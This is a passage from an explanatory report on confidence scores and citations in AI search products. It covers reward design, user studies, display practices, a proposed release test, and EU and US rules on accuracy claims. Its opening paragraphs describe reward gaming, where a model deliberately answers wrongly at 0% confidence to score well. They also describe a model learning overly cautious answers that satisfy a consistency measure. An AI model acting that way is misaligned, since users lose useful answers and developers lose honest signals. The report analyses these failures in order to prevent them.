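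Confidence training has a version of this problem. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The reward used by Damani and colleagues prevents this by adding a point for a right answer. An honest model with a chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is more than the 0 for a deliberate error whenever p is above 0.

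With a logarithmic penalty, by contrast, a model with an even chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Even a sound reward depends on how the developer marks answers. Damani and colleagues required an exact text match for the questions in the table, so their model learned to estimate how likely its answer was to match the answer key, which isn't quite the same as how likely it was to be right.

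Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of a more general form of the problem. A model rewarded in training for consistency, including for describing its own reliability accurately, may learn to give overly cautious answers that satisfy the measure but aren't useful. They suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers.

Automatic checks can still be used despite this objection, but a different checker, and ideally people, should measure the result. Qian and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the choice of checker matters. On 200 questions, their system's citation F1 was 80.1 with its usual checker and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and very different model, so the result didn't depend on the quirks of one checker. When Llama 3 8B checked its own statements, the score was 73.0.

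### When users' questions change

The other objection is that a correction learned on one set of questions may not hold for the next. In the tests by Damani and colleagues, the second model trained to predict errors had a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on the other sets. Training with the Brier penalty did slightly better, but its error still rose from 0.03 to 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. Thresholds have the same weakness, which appeared in the SCOPE study when a threshold from an easy benchmark was applied to a harder one.

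The hedging words that Eikema and colleagues trained a model to use transferred much better, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 on two new question sets. Those sets also asked short factual questions, so they differed only modestly from the training questions. The method also has an easier target, because a model's agreement with itself doesn't depend on whether its answers are true.

A developer can't know in advance what users will ask, but can keep grading a sample of the system's answers to them. With 200 graded answers shown at 80% confidence, a fall in accuracy to 70% would clearly be more than chance, and the developer could then correct the displayed score. Rare subjects would take much longer to reach 200 graded answers, and until then the overall average would hide their errors.

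## What should a product show and disclose so that its signals do not mislead?

Some unsupported citations and misleading scores will get past a developer's checks. Whether users notice them depends partly on what the product displays beside them. The information the developer publishes also affects whether anyone can judge how common these errors are.

### What 21 users complained about

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) observed 21 people who had a doctorate or were studying for one as they used AI search products. In 90-minute video calls, each participant asked questions from their own field and questions on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. They used Google and one of three AI products (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity), and commented aloud on the results. The researchers sorted the comments into 16 failures.

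| Part of the product | Failure | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Too little objective detail | 21 |
| Answer | One-sided answers to debated questions | 19 |
| Answer | Overconfident language | 16 |
| Answer | Simplistic writing without critical thinking | 14 |
| Citations | Sources that don't support the sentence | 21 |
| Citations | Selective use of what a source contains | 19 |
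| Citations | Claims without a citation | 18 |
| Citations | No explanation of why the product chose a source | 15 |
| Sources | Too few sources | 19 |
| Sources | More sources listed than used | 13 |
| Sources | Untrustworthy sources | 12 (of 20) |
| Sources | Several sources with the same content | 12 |
| Interface | No way to select or filter sources | 17 |
| Interface | No chance to clarify the question or guide the answer | 17 |
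| Interface | Extra work to verify the answer | 14 |
| Interface | Unfamiliar citation format | 12 |

These counts show how many people raised a complaint, not how often the failure occurred. The participants were also better than most users at judging answers in their own fields.

Even these experts opened few sources. With the AI products, they opened about one of the 4.3 sources displayed on average, compared with 3.8 sources when they used Google. On debated topics, they opened 0.48 sources when the question matched their opinion and 1.72 when it contradicted their opinion. The AI products' answers usually supported the view in the question, so the experts opened fewer sources when an answer confirmed what they already believed.

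The study led to 16 design recommendations. The researchers devised automatic measures for nine of them, but not for the interface changes. The later DeepTRACE audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out those changes. The recommendations rest on what users said they wanted, because the researchers didn't build and test the designs.

### Six practices

The first three practices in this table draw on those recommendations. The others follow from failures found in tests of links and confidence scores.

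| Practice | Failure it prevents | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Show the supporting passage beside the claim | Readers don't notice that a real page fails to support the sentence | Favourable comments on a similar feature |
| Separate pages read from pages cited | A long list makes the research look more thorough than it was | Complaints about the failure; the remedy rests on argument |
| Mark sentences that have no source | Readers assume that a nearby link covers the sentence | Complaints about the failure; a related experiment with coloured marks lowered trust |
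| Say what event a percentage refers to | Readers take a match score for the chance that the answer is right | Rests on argument |
| Omit a number that hasn't been tested on the product's own questions | Readers take an arbitrary figure for a measurement | Indirect, from an experiment with poorly placed expressions of doubt |
| Say when a link was last checked | Readers mistake a stale link for a fabricated one, or don't realize that a page may have changed | Rests on argument |

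A product should show **the supporting passage** beside its answer. In the ferry example, a quotation would let readers see that the Courier wrote "considering". The product should also show the sentences before and after the quotation, in case they qualify it.

Copilot displayed source information when a user pointed at a sentence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that this helped participants better understand where information came from, but the only participant quoted praising the feature is listed in the paper as a Perplexity user. Copilot users pointed at no more sources than users of the other products did, and they opened the fewest (0.76 on average). They may have learned enough from the preview, or they may have checked less. The study didn't measure whether previews helped anyone catch a wrong citation.

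**Pages read and pages cited.** The study recommends that the number of sources retrieved match the number used. A product could comply by hiding every page it opened but didn't cite, including one that contradicts the answer. Showing two lists, "cited" and "opened but not cited", would avoid this. Each cited page could also be labelled to show whether the system opened it or saw only an extract in the search results. A program can fill in all these labels from the activity log, though the log can't show whether a page influenced the answer.

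Makers need to check each mode of a product separately. In 2024, YouChat cited every source it listed, but by August 2025 its research mode left two-thirds of the sources it listed uncited.

**Sentences without a source.** The study suggests using colour coding or a disclaimer to distinguish the model's own statements from those based on sources. A program can easily find sentences that have no citation marker, so the product can safely label them "no source attached". "No source found" is a stronger claim because it depends on a search and a support check, either of which may be wrong. If a citation link comes at the end of a paragraph, the product could highlight the exact words it covers when the user points at the link.

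A product should show the date it last checked each cited page. From a label such as "page opened on 3 December 2026", readers can tell that the page existed on that date. If it has since disappeared, the product can offer an archived copy. "Opened" is a better word than "verified", which readers could take to mean that somebody had compared the page with the sentence that cites it.

A product that shows a percentage should explain what it refers to. The recalibrated ferry chatbot could display "156 of 200 test answers with this score were right", with the date of the test. Users could then see that the number describes how often answers were right, and how much evidence supports it. A score for how well an answer matches a stored document needs a different label, such as "close match to our timetable".

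If a developer has tested a chatbot only on questions about timetables, the resulting reliability figure shouldn't appear beside an answer about fares. The chatbot may be just as reliable on fares, but the developer hasn't tested that.

### Doubt in the wrong place

An experiment with 210 people gives some indirect evidence about untested numbers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person sees the target pattern but not the AI's pieces. Participants took that person's place and judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. Different groups judged the same moves but saw different messages from the AI.

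With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves. They accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

The researchers looked up which moves were wrong to decide where to place those expressions of doubt, which a real product can't do. For another group of participants, they placed them according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). These participants responded to the doubt but didn't make better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

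The task involved puzzle pieces rather than facts, and participants judged recordings instead of working with the AI themselves. Still, the result supports testing a confidence signal before displaying it. Like a quoted passage, the precise descriptions give the user something specific to compare with what they know.

### What the maker should publish

Users can't measure a product's error rates, so the maker has to publish them. A useful disclosure about citations would give the share of citations that support their sentences, the share of statements without support, the kind of questions tested, the date, and who or what graded the results. A disclosure about confidence scores would include a reliability table with the number of answers in each row. The maker should report results separately for each mode and main subject.

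Narayanan Venkit and colleagues propose thresholds for judging such figures. They call a product acceptable if at least 90% of its citations support their sentences, fewer than 10% of its relevant statements lack support, and fewer than 5% of its listed sources go uncited. The researchers chose these thresholds using their own judgement and expect the thresholds to rise as products improve. In August 2025, 79.1% of GPT-5 Deep Research's citations supported their sentences. This was the best result in the DeepTRACE table, but borderline by the researchers' standard.

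### A release test with shuffled signals

Before releasing a product, a team could test whether its citations and confidence scores help people make decisions. The following design is a proposal, but parts of it have been tried before. Ding and colleagues gave people random links, though they measured trust rather than decisions, and Li and Steyvers reversed an AI's confidence scores in a task with coloured dots.

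The team collects answers to questions like those its users ask, and people grade each one as right or wrong. It then randomly divides testers into three groups that see the same answers. One group sees the real signals, one sees shuffled signals and one sees none. Testers accept or reject each answer and may open any link. The team records what they open and how long they take, and asks at the end whether they noticed anything wrong with the citations or scores. It tells testers beforehand that some answers may contain errors, and afterwards explains the shuffling and gives them the right answers.

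Shuffling citations works best within a single answer. In the ferry example, the link to the timetable might move to the sentence about winter crossings. The list of sources, the number of links and the general subject stay the same, so only someone who compares a source with its sentence will notice the change. A grader must check that the moved links don't happen to support their new sentences.

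A team can shuffle scores between answers. For the travel chatbot with 100 graded answers, this would leave the average confidence at 83.5% but lower the AUROC from 0.59 to about 0.5. That drop is small, so even attentive testers might do no worse with shuffled scores. The team should therefore calculate the AUROC first. If it is already close to 0.5, the score barely helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, however well the product displays it.

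The results below are invented to show how to interpret the test. Each product gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Product | Signals shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Real | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| A | Shuffled | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| A | None | 75% | 60% | 57.5% |
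| B | Real | 85% | 70% | 57.5% |
| B | Shuffled | 85% | 70% | 57.5% |
| B | None | 75% | 60% | 57.5% |

Product A's signals help people, but people do worse with wrong signals than with none, so the team has to keep the signals accurate. Product B's signals make people accept everything 10 points more often, whether or not the signals are real. The team should change how it displays these signals, or remove them, and repeat the test, even though they would look successful in a survey of trust.

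A small test can miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of wrong answers that testers accept, the team needs about 350 decisions on wrong answers in each group. It needs more if each tester makes several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Testers who know they are being watched will probably check more than ordinary users do, so a signal that fails this test is unlikely to do better after release.

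### Fatigue, lost trust and missing signals

More detail can tire users. Fourteen of the 21 participants in the usability study complained about having to verify answers, and one said that five paragraphs with 300 sources wouldn't help her because she would have to check each source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also warn of "search fatigue" from long source lists, although the DeepTRACE audit didn't measure it in users. But not all of these practices add reading. A supporting passage can replace a trip to another website, the list of uncited pages can stay behind a button, and the label for an unsourced sentence needs only a few words. If space is short, the passage should come first, because it helps readers notice when a working link leads to a source that doesn't support the claim.

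Warnings can also lower trust in right answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. A warning on the travel chatbot's 20 least confident answers, for example, would flag more right answers than errors. The warning could still be worthwhile if users check flagged answers instead of rejecting them. If they don't, the developer needs a score that finds errors better before adding a warning. The label "no source attached" also needs testing, because readers may take it as a warning even though it doesn't indicate whether the sentence is right.

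Products should keep imperfect citations and make them easier to check, because removing them can take away a means of checking the answer. Even if half of a product's citations fail to support their sentences, a reader can open a link and see whether it supports the claim. Without links, they would have to start a new search. A confidence percentage, however, can't be checked from a single answer. If a score ranks answers well but its numbers are too high, the product can use the ranking without showing the numbers, for example by listing the three answers most in need of a check.

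### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to declare the accuracy of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 15* pages, developers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for deployers, the organizations that use these systems. Under Article 13, the stated level must be one that the developer has tested and that deployers can expect. The instructions must also list any known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where applicable, help deployers interpret the output.

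These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the act, partly because technical standards were late. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws listed in Annex I.

Neither article mentions citations or confidence scores. If a high-risk system displays confidence scores, the duty to help deployers interpret its output probably covers an explanation of them. A developer could correctly declare 83% accuracy for a system that displays 98% confidence beside every answer, because overall accuracy doesn't measure calibration. The instructions are for deployers, so a member of the public who reads an answer may never see them. Most general search chatbots aren't high-risk systems in any case.

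Article 50 of the act covers more products and has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system and to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Providers of systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. These duties do not cover whether the content's sources exist or support it.

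### Two US cases about accuracy claims

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-generated text as over 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company lacked reliable evidence for this claim and had trained or adjusted the model to classify only academic writing, although its customers submitted marketing text. Testing found about 53% accuracy on AI-generated text that wasn't academic. An untested confidence score poses the same problem, because the number doesn't describe performance on the material users submit.

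The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025, according to Goodman and Metrey (2025), in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detection products only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers, according to the FTC's announcement approving the order. The version published for comment also required the company to describe its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC. The order binds only Workado, covers only products that detect AI-generated content, and doesn't mention citations or confidence scores beside individual answers.

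An earlier state case involved a product that generates text. On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that was receiving patient data in real time from at least four major Texas hospitals (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General alleged that the company had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products, but Pieces denied wrongdoing.

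The settlement requires Pieces to explain what any accuracy metric in its marketing means and how it calculated the figure. This is similar to stating what event a percentage refers to, but it covers claims about the product as a whole, not citations or the confidence score beside a particular answer. A regulator could argue under US law against deceptive claims that an unfounded "95% confident" label misleads consumers, but neither case tested that argument.
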